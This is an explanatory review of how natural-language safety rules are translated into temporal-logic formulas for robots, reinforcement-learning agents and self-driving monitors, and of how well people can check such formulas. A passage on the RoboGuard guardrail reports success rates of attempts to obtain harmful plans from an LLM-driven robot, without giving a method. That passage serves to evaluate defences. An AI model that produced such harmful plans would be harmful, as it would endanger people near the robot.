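In 114 of 120 test translations, the machine Gemma generated behaved exactly like one that an expert had written for the same task. The other six were malformed. This test requires an expert's version for comparison, which a warehouse owner who needs a translator would not have. Parac and Ardon also trained their agents with the experts' machines, so they did not test the whole pipeline from sentence to trained agent.

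These machines define tasks and rewards, and using them for safety rules is an extension. An agent that steps on a triangle only loses the reward it could still have earned, so the rule works like a penalty and does not prevent the step. Trained agents completed the grid task in 95% of test episodes. In a simulated room, where the agent had to pick up three balls in order and never a box, they succeeded in 56% of episodes, and perfect labels raised this only to 58%. The success rate does not show how many failures involved picking up a box. An engineer could enforce the rule with a shield that blocks every action that would move the automaton into its rejecting state, but the shield would have to predict the next labels before the agent acts.

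### General rules become rules for one scene

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a system that uses formulas to block actions. Before deployment, a designer writes a few general rules, such as respecting privacy, not harming people and avoiding hazardous areas. As the robot drives, it uses a camera, a laser scanner and an object detector to build a map of places, objects and the paths between them. GPT-4o receives the rules, the map and a list of the robot's commands, all as text, and writes formulas about the commands.

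Suppose the map shows a person at region 2 and a construction area at region 5. The rules about harm and hazards could then become

G ¬goto(region_2) ∧ G ¬goto(region_5)

GPT-4o has already worked out which places are off limits, so the formula mentions neither people nor hazards. Software turns the formula into an automaton and runs the proposed plan through it. If the plan ends in an accepting state, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the software returns the safety formula in place of the plan. The plans in these tests came from a language model, not from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but the check needs only the list of commands.

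In one test on a real robot, the map contained no people at first, so GPT-4o wrote no constraints and the robot explored freely. After the mapping software added a person, GPT-4o wrote a constraint that kept the robot from driving into them. If the detector missed a person, GPT-4o would not write a constraint for them.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the robot's plan always satisfies the generated formula. They add that safety also requires an accurate map and a formula that matches what the designer means by safety. The designer approves the general rules, but nobody approves the formulas GPT-4o writes while the robot is working, and no second model reviews them. In one set of tests, 4.3% of attempts to obtain a harmful plan succeeded when GPT-4o reasoned step by step before writing the formulas, and 12.8% succeeded when it wrote them directly. The researchers attribute such failures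 to missing or inappropriate formulas, since the automaton enforces whatever formulas it receives.

The guardrail was also tested with two other sets of rules. The set for a disaster-response robot, which has to look for victims, drops the privacy rule and adds one against obstructing first responders. The set for a construction robot, which has to enter hazardous areas, keeps only the rules on privacy and harm. The guardrail let through one unsafe plan in these tests and did not interfere with the safe tasks. A designer can therefore change the rules without writing any logic, although each set was tested on only two kinds of unsafe behaviour, both of which its rules plainly forbid.

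The rule about obstruction is harder to translate. The researchers' instructions to GPT-4o suggest this pattern for a place a that the robot must not block:

G (goto(a) → F ¬goto(a))

The formula means that whenever the robot is commanded to go to a, there is a later step at which it is not commanded to go there. The formula sets no time limit, and it describes commands rather than positions. Suppose a plan sends the robot to an emergency exit and then has it answer the user's question. At the second step the command is "answer", so goto(exit) is false and the formula holds, even though the robot is still standing in the exit.

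### A rule that also requires water

The crowd workers' rule against visiting lava before water shows how a fluent translation can go wrong. The English word "until" suggests the operator of the same name, which logicians call strong until and which also requires the agent to reach water:

¬lava U water

The weak version, written W, drops that requirement:

¬lava W water, which is short for (¬lava U water) ∨ G ¬lava

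The two formulas differ on a run in which the agent never touches either material:

| Run | Strong until | Weak until |
| --- | --- | --- |
| grass, water, lava | true | true |
| grass, lava, water | false | false |
| grass, grass, grass | false | true |

An agent that stays on grass obeys the English sentence but violates the strong formula. If the designer penalizes that violation, the agent will learn to look for water.

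*NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an existing benchmark for translators. The sentence begins "Do not visit AP1 before reaching AP2", and the reference answer uses strong until, which requires the robot to reach AP2 eventually. This is harmless here because the rest of the sentence requires the robot to enter AP1 eventually, which it can do only after reaching AP2. The same translation would be wrong if the sentence ended after its first half.

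### Wrong formulas, wrong symbols and misread images

A translated rule can fail even if its temporal operators are right. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping. Many translation systems replace the two phrases with placeholders and write F (p₁ ∧ F p₂), which has the correct structure. But the robot's software has no symbol for "bookbag" or "shipping", only `backpack` and `loading_dock`, so somebody still has to match the words to those symbols.

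GinSign uses a small language model to choose a command and then objects of the types that command accepts. In the warehouse test, it had to choose from 5 commands and 82 names. An earlier system, Lang2LTL, matches phrases to symbols by similarity. It got the structure of every warehouse sentence right, but only 38.8% of its formulas had both the correct structure and the correct symbols, compared with 95.0% for GinSign.

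That result applies to a vocabulary GinSign had seen in training. When English and colleagues withheld some of the symbols, accuracy on the withheld warehouse commands was 85%. GinSign also has to assign every phrase to some symbol in the vocabulary, so if a packer writes a rule about wet floors and the software has no symbol for them, it will produce a complete formula about something else. The researchers scored the translations against reference formulas, so the model did not judge itself, but the method has no step where a person approves the formula.

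GinSign's symbols are names in a program, and the method involves no images. Parac and Ardon measured how well Gemma recognized their predicates in pictures. The table shows error rates from these separate tests:

| Kind of error | Test | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong or malformed formula | Parac and Ardon, 120 translations | 5% |
| Wrong formula | Saha and colleagues, four benchmarks | 6–24% |
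| Wrong formula | Saha and colleagues, two benchmarks without ambiguous sentences | 0–4% |
| Right structure, wrong symbols | Lang2LTL, three domains | 26–61% |
| Right structure, wrong symbols | GinSign, three domains | 2–7% |
| Predicate misread from an image | Gemma, coloured grid | 0.4% |
| Predicate misread from an image | Gemma, robot with drawer and window | 14.3% |

The rates are not directly comparable, because a wrong formula affects every run, while a misread image affects one moment. The average for the robot scene also hides large differences between predicates. Gemma was right about whether the cube was in the drawer 99.3% of the time, but about whether the window was fully open only 59.0% of the time. The window was fully open in 36.1% of the images, so always answering "no" would have been right more often. Gemma also labelled only every tenth frame of this scene, and software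 filled in the rest, so a brief contact between a robot and a person could be missed if it happened between labelled frames.

To limit the damage from wrong labels, Parac and Ardon keep a probability for each state of the automaton. Suppose the agent is on a triangle in 2% of steps, and the model reports a triangle 90% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there is not. After a first report, the probability that the agent has really stepped on a triangle is

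0.02 × 0.90 / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

If the penalty for entering the rejecting state is 1 point, the agent loses 0.27 points. This method raised the success rate from 59% to 98% when the task was to open both the drawer and the window. It reached only 53% when the task was to close and lock them, compared with 97% with perfect labels.

A probability is useful for training, but a shield must either allow or block an action, so someone would have to decide how likely a violation must be before the shield blocks it. The calculation also requires the model's error rates for each predicate. Parac and Ardon estimated these from correctly labelled images, so the method still requires some labelling.

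### Comparing formulas by the runs they permit

Two formulas can look different and mean the same, or look alike and differ on an important case. NeuroSTAR, the system of Saha and colleagues, therefore compares translations by the runs they permit. It works as follows:

1. Two language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each translate the sentence twice, once with little randomness and once with a lot.
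2. Software checks the syntax and the symbols, then turns each formula into an automaton.
3. For each formula, the software builds further automata that accept only the runs on which it disagrees with the others, and it extracts a few short examples.
4. A language model judges whether each example fits the original sentence.
5. The translators receive these judgements and try again, until the formulas agree closely enough.

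If one translator uses strong until for the lava rule and another uses weak until, the software can find the run "grass, grass, grass", which satisfies only the weak version. The judge then decides whether an agent that stays on grass has obeyed the sentence. This is easier than choosing between two formulas, and a packer could do it too, though how reliably people make such judgements is a separate question. NeuroSTAR used weak until for a traffic rule about staying put until a vehicle has passed.

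In the tests, Kimi K2.5 was both the judge and one of the translators, so if it misunderstands a sentence, it may make the same mistake in both roles. When all the formulas are equivalent, it has nothing to judge, so four translations with strong until would pass unexamined. Saha and colleagues accept this because they found the models were much less likely to agree on a wrong formula than on a correct one. The method does not include a step where a person approves the result.

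The comparison improved accuracy only slightly. With ambiguous sentences removed from the two benchmarks, NeuroSTAR got 96.4% and 100% of formulas right, while the same models working alone averaged 93.4% and 97.4%. With those sentences included, NeuroSTAR did slightly worse than the models alone on one benchmark.

Part of the difficulty is that some benchmark sentences are ambiguous. Saha and colleagues removed 60 sentence-formula pairs from two benchmarks because the English had two reasonable readings. For example, "first go to AP1, then proceed to AP2" might or might not forbid an earlier visit to AP2. A translator cannot determine from the sentence alone which reading its author intended.

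### Asking the author of the requirement

*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) puts such questions to the requirement's author. It produces formulas in signal temporal logic, in which G[0,30] means "at every moment in the next 30 seconds". The system checks whether a requirement is vague, meaning that it lacks a time, a number or a logical connection, or ambiguous, meaning that it can plausibly be read in more than one way.

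A language model trained on examples of vague requirements identifies what information is missing, and GPT-4o writes a question about each gap. If the warehouse owner writes that the robot must slow down soon after a person appears, the system should ask how soon and to what speed. GPT-4o then adds the answers to the sentence, and the check starts again.

Another trained detector decides whether the sentence is ambiguous enough to need a question. If so, GPT-4o translates the sentence into several formulas and turns each one back into English. It compares these versions with the original and asks the sentence's author about the differences. The questions cover times, numbers, logic and references such as "it". No category covers the meaning of a predicate, so the system might never ask whether a driver inside a forklift cab counts as a person.

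Fang and colleagues' main example begins with a requirement that between 10 and 150 seconds, if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2, signal x₂ will decrease for the next 30 seconds. The system asks how much x₂ should decrease, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user says that they begin when x₁ first exceeds 0.2. The final formula is

F[10,150] (x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30] (x₂ < 0.5)

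The formula does not contain the second answer. Both intervals count from the start of the run, so the right-hand side restricts x₂ only during the first 30 seconds. Suppose x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds, and x₂ is 0.4 for the first 30 seconds and 0.9 from then on. The formula is true, but x₂ did not decrease when it should have. The formula also turns a decrease of 0.5 into a value below 0.5. The following version would at least start the clock at the right time, although it restarts it whenever x₁ is above 0.2, not only the first time:

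G[10,150] (x₁ > 0.2 → G[0,30] (x₂ < 0.5))

In this process, the user confirms English sentences, and the language model writes the formula only after the last confirmation. Nobody approves the formula, so an error in the final step goes unnoticed. GPT-4o compares formulas to find questions for the user, but it does not check the final translation.

In tests with unclear requirements, ClarifySTL produced correct formulas in 91.5% to 98.4% of cases, depending on the kind of problem. The people who answered its questions had at least three years' experience with this logic, so a packer might find the questions harder. The generated and reference formulas agreed on only 83% and 85% of sampled signals in the full test sets, so errors remained after clarification.

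### The formula as an input to the policy

*Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula to the policy instead of to a shield. The policy is a vision-language-action model that flies a simulated quadcopter using camera images and an English instruction. The instruction might be to circle a table, while a formula in signal temporal logic specifies how far to stay from it. One network can therefore follow different rules without being retrained for each.

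A program generated the training formulas, and another checked recorded flights against them. The policy first learned to imitate flights that satisfied the formula. It then learned from pairs of similar flights, one that satisfied the formula and one that broke it. The share of flights that satisfied the formula was 24.8 to 40.7 percentage points higher than with the original policy, which received no formula. Success at the task given in English fell by at most 1.8 points.

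The user supplies the formula directly and is responsible for getting it right, so there is no translation for a model to judge. Wang and colleagues assume the formula does not conflict with the English task. The lava rule would be awkward to enter because the part of the network that processes formulas has symbols for "always" and "eventually" but not for "until". The user would have to write a separate case for each moment at which the agent might reach water.

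Nothing enforces the formula during flight. The program that checked the training flights could use the true positions of the drone and the obstacles, but in flight the policy has only its camera images and must estimate the distance to the table within its own network. To guarantee the distance, an engineer would have to add a way to measure it from the camera images and a shield that checks the formula at every step.

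## Traffic law monitored from camera images

In most of the cases so far, the people who built a system chose its requirement or asked a user for one. For driving, a legislature has already written the requirements, but an engineer who formalises traffic law still has to decide what the law's words mean in an image.

In *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs* (2024), Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues at the University of Virginia built a monitor for Virginia's driving code. The monitor is a program that watches a self-driving car and reports when it breaks a rule but, unlike a shield, does not block anything. *Scene Flow Specifications* (2025), by Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, extended the method to rules that depend on what a particular vehicle does over time.

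### A street as a graph

Both methods turn each view of the road into a scene graph. Every object, such as a car, a lane or a traffic light, is a node, and every relation between two objects is a labelled arrow, such as "is in" or "controls traffic of". A node can have attributes, such as a car's speed or the colour of a light. One node, called ego, stands for the self-driving car.

A predicate is a query on this graph. In the group's code repository, less-lab-uva's *Scene Graph Safety Monitoring (SGSM)*, the predicate "a stop sign controls ego's lane" takes four steps:

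1. Follow the "is in" arrows from ego to find its lanes.
2. Find all the nodes that are stop signs.
3. Follow the "controls traffic of" arrows from the signs to their lanes.
4. Check whether any lane appears in both results.

Software turns a temporal formula over such predicates into an automaton. For every frame, the monitor builds the graph, runs the queries and updates the automaton. It reports a violation only when nothing that happens later could satisfy the formula. The monitor therefore reports nothing if a run ends while a car is still waiting at an intersection, which avoids the earlier problem with strong until.

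### From "too closely" to a formula

Section 46.2-816 of the Virginia code forbids drivers to follow another vehicle "more closely than is reasonable and prudent", given the speed of both vehicles, the traffic and the state of the road. The simplest formula is

G ¬tooClose

This catches every violation, but it also flags a car that is too close only for an instant, for example because another driver has cut in. Following takes time, so a second attempt uses the operator X, which means "at the next frame":

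G ¬(tooClose ∧ X tooClose)

Suppose ego is close behind a van in one frame, changes lanes, and is close behind a car in the next. The predicate is true in both frames because some vehicle is too close in each. The formula doesn't identify which vehicle, so the monitor reports a violation even though ego has followed neither.

Woodlief and colleagues therefore add a variable e that stands for the same vehicle throughout:

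¬(tooCloseTo(e) ∧ X tooCloseTo(e))

The monitor runs a separate copy of the automaton for each vehicle and starts new copies at every frame, so the formula needs no G. In the example, the predicate changes from true to false for the van and from false to true for the car, so neither copy reports a violation. If ego stays behind the van, the van's copy reports a violation.

The final version covers any follower f and any leader e. Let C mean that f is behind e in the same lane and too close to it, and that e is not stopped. The rule is then

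(¬C ∧ X C) → X ¬(C for T frames in a row)

Once f gets too close to e, it must not stay that close for T frames. Because f can be any vehicle, the monitor also checks other road users. The left side of the formula requires a moment at which the gap became too small, so the rule does not apply to a car that is already tailgating in the first frame until that car drops back and gets too close again.

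The second X is essential. The researchers' preprint includes it in the general pattern for such rules but omits it from the table of finished formulas. Without it, the T frames on the right side start with the present one, where the left side requires C to be false, so the printed formula is true for every possible run. The researchers' program must have used a different version, since it did report violations of this rule, but an engineer who copied the formula from the table would get a monitor that never reports tailgating.

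### What the statutes leave open

The table lists choices the researchers had to make for several rules. The last one comes from *SD4AS* (Toledo, 2025), a dissertation that also uses such rules to train driving systems.

| Question | Answer | Who settled it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How near is too close? | Whatever the graph labels "too close" | Whoever writes the software that builds the graph |
| How long must a car stay close to be following? | 0.5 or 2.5 seconds | Woodlief and colleagues |
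| How should one measure the 3-foot gap to a bicycle? | At least 2 metres from centre to centre | Woodlief and colleagues |
| When do two cars reach an intersection at "approximately the same time"? | When both arrive between one frame and the next | Woodlief and colleagues |
| When has a car reached an intersection? | When the graph places its lane inside the intersection | Woodlief and colleagues, using the graph's map of the road |
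| When has a car stopped? | At 0.1 m/s or less, with no minimum duration | Toledo, following the simulator's speed controller |

The first choice is the hardest to see because the formula contains only the name "tooClose", which is defined in the graph software. Woodlief and colleagues note that the definition could account for speed and road conditions, as the statute requires. They also point out that legislators wrote these rules for human drivers and human law enforcement.

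The researchers chose some of the other numbers to test the rules, not to reflect the law. No vehicle stayed too close for 2.5 seconds, so they added the half-second version, which they call unreasonably strict, to show that the rule could detect violations. Likewise, every car kept at least 2 metres from bicycles, so they tested a 7-metre version.

The meaning of "approximately the same time" depends on the frame rate. The two cars must arrive within 0.05 seconds of each other at 20 frames a second, and within 0.5 seconds at 2 frames a second. The researchers used both rates in different tests.

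Such choices can greatly change the number of violations a monitor reports. One rule in the earlier monitor limits how long a car may take to leave an intersection. On the same set of drives, less-lab-uva lists 28 violations with a limit of 5 seconds, 11 with 10 seconds and 6 with 15 seconds.

### Eight formulas and 110 sections

The chapter of the code that regulates traffic has 207 sections. Woodlief and colleagues set aside 93 that do not apply to a self-driving car, such as the limit on a person's daily driving hours. Of the other 114, the earlier method could express 87 fully and 8 partly. Tracking individual vehicles brings the total to 110. The remaining four are too vague to formalise. One bans reckless driving, defined as driving that endangers life, limb or property.

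The researchers judged 110 sections expressible, but their paper gives formulas for only eight, and even these may cover only part of a section. When an emergency vehicle approaches with its siren and lights on, Section 46.2-829 requires other drivers to pull over to the nearest edge of the road, clear of any intersection, and stay there until it has passed. Their formula checks only that a car arriving at an intersection waits while an emergency vehicle with its lights on is there.

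### Violations with a perfect view

Woodlief and colleagues monitored three research systems, TCP, LAV and InterFuser, over 30 test drives in the simulator CARLA. TCP steers from a single camera image, while InterFuser uses three cameras and a laser scanner. The table shows all the violations:

| Rule | By the tested cars | By other vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yield to a vehicle that reached the intersection first | 34 | 69 |
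| Leave an intersection in the lane that matches the one you came from | 9 | 1 |
| Stay 7 metres from a bicycle when passing | 2 | 0 |
| Yield to the vehicle on the right if both arrive together | 0 | 1 |

No tested car broke the rule about emergency vehicles, but any drive without an emergency vehicle satisfies that rule automatically. *STADA* (2026) addresses this kind of gap by generating test scenes from the formulas. Each formula has a precondition that triggers the rule and a postcondition that the car must then meet.

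A program built each of the monitor's graphs from the simulator's record of where everything was, not from camera images, so none of the alarms came from an error in the graph. The experiment therefore tests the formulas, but does not show how many false alarms or missed violations would result from graphs built from images.

Some alarms were doubtful even with perfect graphs. The researchers ran the monitor on three recorded scenarios that came with the simulator, in which they expected no violations. The monitor reported four failures to yield, all by other vehicles. In three cases, a car had stopped several metres behind the line, so under the formula's definition it had not reached the intersection and had no place in the order. The fourth was by an ambulance that ran a stop sign. One formula required ego to let the ambulance through, and another counted the ambulance's failure to yield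 to ego as a violation. The researchers do not report how many of the 34 violations by the tested cars have similar causes.

On a real road, the graph software would also have to recognise the same vehicle from frame to frame. Suppose a car tailgates a van for 80 frames (4 seconds at 20 frames a second) and the limit is 50. If the software labels the van as a new vehicle halfway through, the monitor counts two periods of 40 frames and reports no violation. Toledo later trained vision-language models to build scene graphs from camera images, which removes the need for the simulator's records but introduces such errors.

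The monitor can also be slow. When it checked the rules in parallel and only for violations by the ego vehicle, it finished 99.6% of frames within half a second, not counting the time to build the graph, but the slowest frame took 13 seconds. The time grows with the number of vehicles, so delays are most likely at busy intersections, where the rules about yielding matter most.

A car can recognise an object correctly and still respond incorrectly. Woodlief and colleagues describe a crash between a Cruise self-driving car and a fire truck on its way to an emergency. According to Cruise, the car identified the truck almost immediately but had difficulty predicting its path, because the truck had moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light. By this account, the predicate "emergency vehicle" was correct and the failure occurred at a later step.

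### Language models read the driving code

Writing these formulas by hand takes a lot of work, so Saha and colleagues applied their translator, NeuroSTAR, to 108 sections of the same code. The sections average 273 words, compared with 9 for sentences in one of their standard benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first read the code and listed 352 predicates. NeuroSTAR then produced a final formula for 107 sections, but one of those formulas was true whatever the car did.

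The other 106 sections had no correct formulas to compare with. For each section, software found a shortest run that broke the formula, and two of the researchers judged whether this run also broke the law. If they disagreed, a third researcher decided. The formulas for 89 sections, or 84%, passed.

This test can reveal a formula that forbids something legal, but not one that permits something illegal. The formula for emergency vehicles, which the researchers present as an example of the system's strengths, permits something illegal. The statute requires drivers to pull over as quickly as traffic and road conditions permit, but NeuroSTAR translated this as "eventually". A driver who blocks an ambulance for a minute, and stops at the edge of the road only after the ambulance has found a way past, still satisfies the formula. The test would not expose this error because it uses only a shortest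 run that breaks the formula, and in such a run the driver never pulls over, which does break the law.

Other errors came from the list of predicates. Distances, speeds and named roads often disappeared from the formulas because no predicate expressed them. For section 46.2-868.1, on aggressive driving, NeuroSTAR wrote

G ¬ego_aggressive_driving

Woodlief and colleagues had classified this section of traffic law as one of the four that nobody could formalise. The formula is valid logic, but it doesn't define what counts as aggressive, so whoever grounds the predicate must decide.

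The school-bus rule, section 46.2-859, has a clearer structure. Drivers must stop while a school bus is loading or unloading passengers, which NeuroSTAR expresses with "until". The rule is difficult to ground in images because a camera may show a stationary bus but not the children on its far side. Someone has to decide which visible signs, such as flashing lights or an open door, mean that passengers are getting on or off.

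### Using the rules to train a driver

The three tested systems learned from recorded driving, not through reinforcement learning. The monitor would work the same way for a reinforcement learning agent because it uses only the graphs, not the policy. An engineer could penalize the agent for each violation. The agent would also need to observe the automaton's state, since the same action can be legal or illegal depending on what happened before.

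A shield would be harder to build than a monitor. Toledo notes that shields usually choose safe actions from a known state, whereas a network that drives from images often has no defined way to recover that state. With a monitor, the engineer can leave some time to react by adding a safety margin, for example by having it report a car that comes within 25 centimetres of the opposing lane.

Toledo did use some rules in training, by penalising TCP and InterFuser for outputs that broke them and adjusting the weight of the penalty automatically. The table compares average results per test drive after this training with those after the same amount of extra training without the rules.

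| System and extra training | Infraction | Without the rules | With the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCP, 5 passes through the data | Stop sign | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| TCP, 5 passes | Car stuck | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| TCP, 15 passes | Stop sign | 1.06 | 0.76 |
| TCP, 15 passes | Car stuck | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| InterFuser, 7 passes | Red light | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| InterFuser, 7 passes | Ran out of time | 0.14 | 0.23 |

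These training rules apply to one frame at a time. When a stop sign controls the lane, the car must brake if it is moving faster than 0.1 m/s, and otherwise it must accelerate, provided that nothing is within 7 metres ahead. Read literally, the rule requires a car that has stopped and begun to move again to brake as soon as it exceeds 0.1 m/s, if the sign still controls its lane. This could be one reason some of the cars got stuck. The monitor's version of the stop-sign rule avoids this problem because its automaton records that the car has already stopped.

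## Can people tell whether a specification is right?

Having a person read a formula before a robot uses it is an obvious safeguard, but few of the systems described so far include this step. Users of ClarifySTL, for example, approve only English sentences. Readers can also miss errors, though researchers often assume they would find them because every symbol has an exact meaning. The specialists who published the faulty braking formula did not notice that it put the obstacle behind the vehicle.

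In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) first looked for evidence that people can understand formal specifications. They searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined temporal logic with words such as "interpretable" and "explainable". Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people can understand them. Three of the 25 cited social science research to support the claim, but none of the three used that research in designing its method. None of the 25 tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

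### A game of capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then ran a test of their own with 62 adults, whom they recruited from a pool of volunteers at MIT and from research groups in formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases, drawn at random from a set of 60. A case consisted of a starting position on a grid and a specification in signal temporal logic that limited what the blue team could do. Blue wins by reaching a flag and bringing it home without running into any red agents, which never move. Participants chose one of three answers:

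- The specification is valid, so every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because a plan can satisfy it and still lose.

The difficulty lies in the word "every". Suppose that blue starts at home, there are no red agents, and the specification is

F[0,20] flag ∧ F[0,30] home

This requires blue to be at the flag at some point in the first 20 steps and at home at some point in the first 30. A plan that fetches the flag and carries it home satisfies the formula and wins. But blue is already at home at step 0, so a plan that walks to the flag and stays there satisfies it too, and loses. To exclude that plan, the formula has to start looking for "home" only after blue has reached the flag:

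F[0,20] (flag ∧ F[0,10] home)

A reviewer who stops after finding one winning plan will approve the first formula.

### Less accurate than always answering "valid"

On average, participants judged 13.6 of their 30 cases correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%. Participants did not know that half of the 60 specifications were valid, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, which is higher than their average.

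Participants in a study by Siu and colleagues tended to approve specifications, whether or not they were valid. The researchers measured this with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, for which 0.8 conventionally counts as large. On valid specifications, participants gave more right answers than wrong ones (d = 0.82). On specifications that allowed a loss, they gave more wrong answers than right ones (d = −1.12). The researchers suspect that many people looked for a single winning plan and checked no further.

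For safety, approving a faulty formula is worse than rejecting a correct one. Suppose a language model gets 80 of 100 formulas right, and a reviewer approves 80% of the correct formulas and 60% of the faulty ones. The reviewer then approves 64 correct formulas and 12 faulty ones, and rejects 16 correct ones. About 16% of the approved formulas are faulty, compared with 20% before the review.

People who rated themselves as more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The researchers had lowered some of these ratings because some participants had mistaken everyday arithmetic for formal logic. The 13 people with the highest ratings were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice (d = 0.12).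 A warehouse owner therefore could not identify the reliable judgements by asking reviewers how sure they were.

Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. The format made no detectable difference to how accurately they judged the specifications, even though many preferred the text. Forgetting what the symbols meant cannot fully explain the errors, because the text version replaced every symbol with words. Longer and more deeply nested formulas were not significantly harder to judge either, although they ranged only from 17 to 49 symbols.

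The task was new to all the participants, and a wrong approval cost them 67 cents, whereas with a real robot it could lead to a colleague being injured. Siu and colleagues do not claim that people who check real robots would be equally accurate.

### Making reviewers show their work

In 2024, researchers at the same laboratory, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, tried a teaching method on 55 adults. They used a similar game, in which the agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to a red player. Before calling a specification valid, people in two of the three groups had to draw three plans that satisfied it and won the game. Before calling it invalid, they had to draw one plan that satisfied it and lost. For one of these two groups, software checked whether each plan satisfied the specification. Everyone judged ten cases, this time with only two possible answers.

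| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No plans required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Plans required, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Plans required, with software feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

These figures leave out eight people who gave up and four who talked through their reasoning aloud. All three groups scored above the 50% expected from guessing, but they did not differ significantly from one another. Drawing plans roughly doubled the time without clearly improving the judgements. The scores are higher than in the first experiment, but so is the score expected from guessing, so they do not show that people got better at the task.

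The method's built-in weakness is that three winning plans don't show that every other plan satisfying the specification also wins, although a single losing plan that satisfies it proves it invalid. When a specification was faulty, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn plans that satisfied it than people who rejected it. They understood the formula well enough to follow it, but they did not find a losing plan that satisfied it. In the group without feedback, 34% of the plans did not satisfy the specification.

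The follow-up also weakens the earlier finding of a bias towards approval, which did not clearly reappear. Accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. Familiarity with formal methods made no significant difference either, but only seven participants rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5.

### Operators that people misread

Both experiments tested whole specifications, so they cannot show which parts of a formula people misunderstood. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied this for linear temporal logic, the simpler language without measured quantities. They got the idea at a research talk on robot planning, where the speaker made a mistake while introducing the logic and the audience did not notice, even though some of them knew the logic.

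They surveyed three classes of students and 29 researchers over two years. The participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether particular runs satisfied a formula. The table applies four of the misreadings to the warehouse robot:

| Formula | What some readers think | What the formula means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| stopped U aisle clear | The robot may wait forever if the aisle never clears | The aisle must clear at some point |
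| stopped U aisle clear | The robot must stop being stopped once the aisle clears | The robot may stay where it is |
| person → distance > 1 m | The rule applies at every step | The rule applies only at the first step, because "always" is missing |
| F G docked | Once the robot docks, it must stay | The robot may dock, leave and come back for good |

The first misreading was especially common. About half of the 57 students in one class made it when translating formulas into English, as did 9 of 11 in another and two of the researchers. A reviewer who reads "until" this way would approve the version of the lava rule that also forces the agent to find water. Similarly, a reviewer who mentally supplies the missing "always" will approve a rule that stops applying after a tenth of a second.

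Greenman and colleagues made a small slip with "until" themselves. They describe the formula G red U ¬red as unsatisfiable, presumably because a light cannot be red forever and then stop being red. But the formula is true of any run in which the light is not red at the start, because ¬red then holds immediately and there are no earlier steps at which G red must hold.

### The case for review

The same surveys provide the best argument for having people review machine-written formulas. Students made errors in 23% to 24% of their translations from logic into English and in 47% of those from English into logic. For researchers, the rates were 15% and 28%. Both groups were much better at reading formulas than writing them, and researchers were better at both, so it makes some sense to have a specialist review formulas that a language model writes.

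Checking a specification takes more than reading its formulas correctly. In a 2014 test by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, which Siu and colleagues review, students of Z, another formal language, identified symbols correctly 89% of the time, but were right about logical implications 79% of the time and about incomplete operations 63% of the time. Siu and colleagues' own task was harder because it required people to think through everything a formula permits. They also cite earlier work by Vinter, who found that years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training.

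Explanations might help reviewers who have neither. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, asked six language models to translate 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each. For each formula, the models also had to explain briefly which part of the requirement each piece came from. The researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand, and the share that were correct ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2.

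The worst results came from a short requirement that permits an operator to override a system manually except under two special conditions, e and h. Only 17% of the translations were correct. GPT 5-mini, for example, wrote

G ((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

where a means that the automatic mode is active and p that manual override is permitted. The formula guarantees the override when neither condition holds. When e or h does hold, the left side is false and the formula imposes no restriction, so it allows the override exactly when the requirement forbids it. The missing half would be something like G ((e ∨ h) → X ¬p).

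Newcomb and Ochoa write that the explanations made the formulas easier to understand, and they recommend a program that draws a formula as a timeline. They did not test either aid on non-experts, so this is their own impression. Such a test would need to check whether readers notice when an explanation does not match its formula. For example, someone could explain the override formula as allowing the operator to override the system except under e and h. A reader would agree with that explanation and approve the formula, even though it does not have that meaning.

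Examples of behaviour avoid that problem if software derives them from the formula. Siu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers sample runs along with the specification. The Lincoln Laboratory researchers suggest picking runs that only just satisfy it, which software can find because signal temporal logic gives the margin by which each run satisfies or violates a specification. For the warehouse owner's rule, the robot in one such run would pass a packer at full speed, 1.01 metres away. A packer could reject that without reading any logic. The follow-up experiment does not count against this idea, because people had to think of the examples themselves.

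Siu and colleagues also propose asking reviewers which of several specifications is valid, so that they can't default to answering "yes". Another option is to choose reviewers who habitually look for loopholes. One participant in the follow-up imagined that the robot was trying to get caught, then checked whether the specification would allow it. The researchers wonder whether lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants would do better than logicians, but they have not tested this.

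### What a camera adds to the review

Participants in the grid games knew what every symbol meant. The flag's position was exact, and there was no doubt about which agents were red. With a camera, the grounding that links images to symbols can be wrong even when the formula is right, so someone has to review both.

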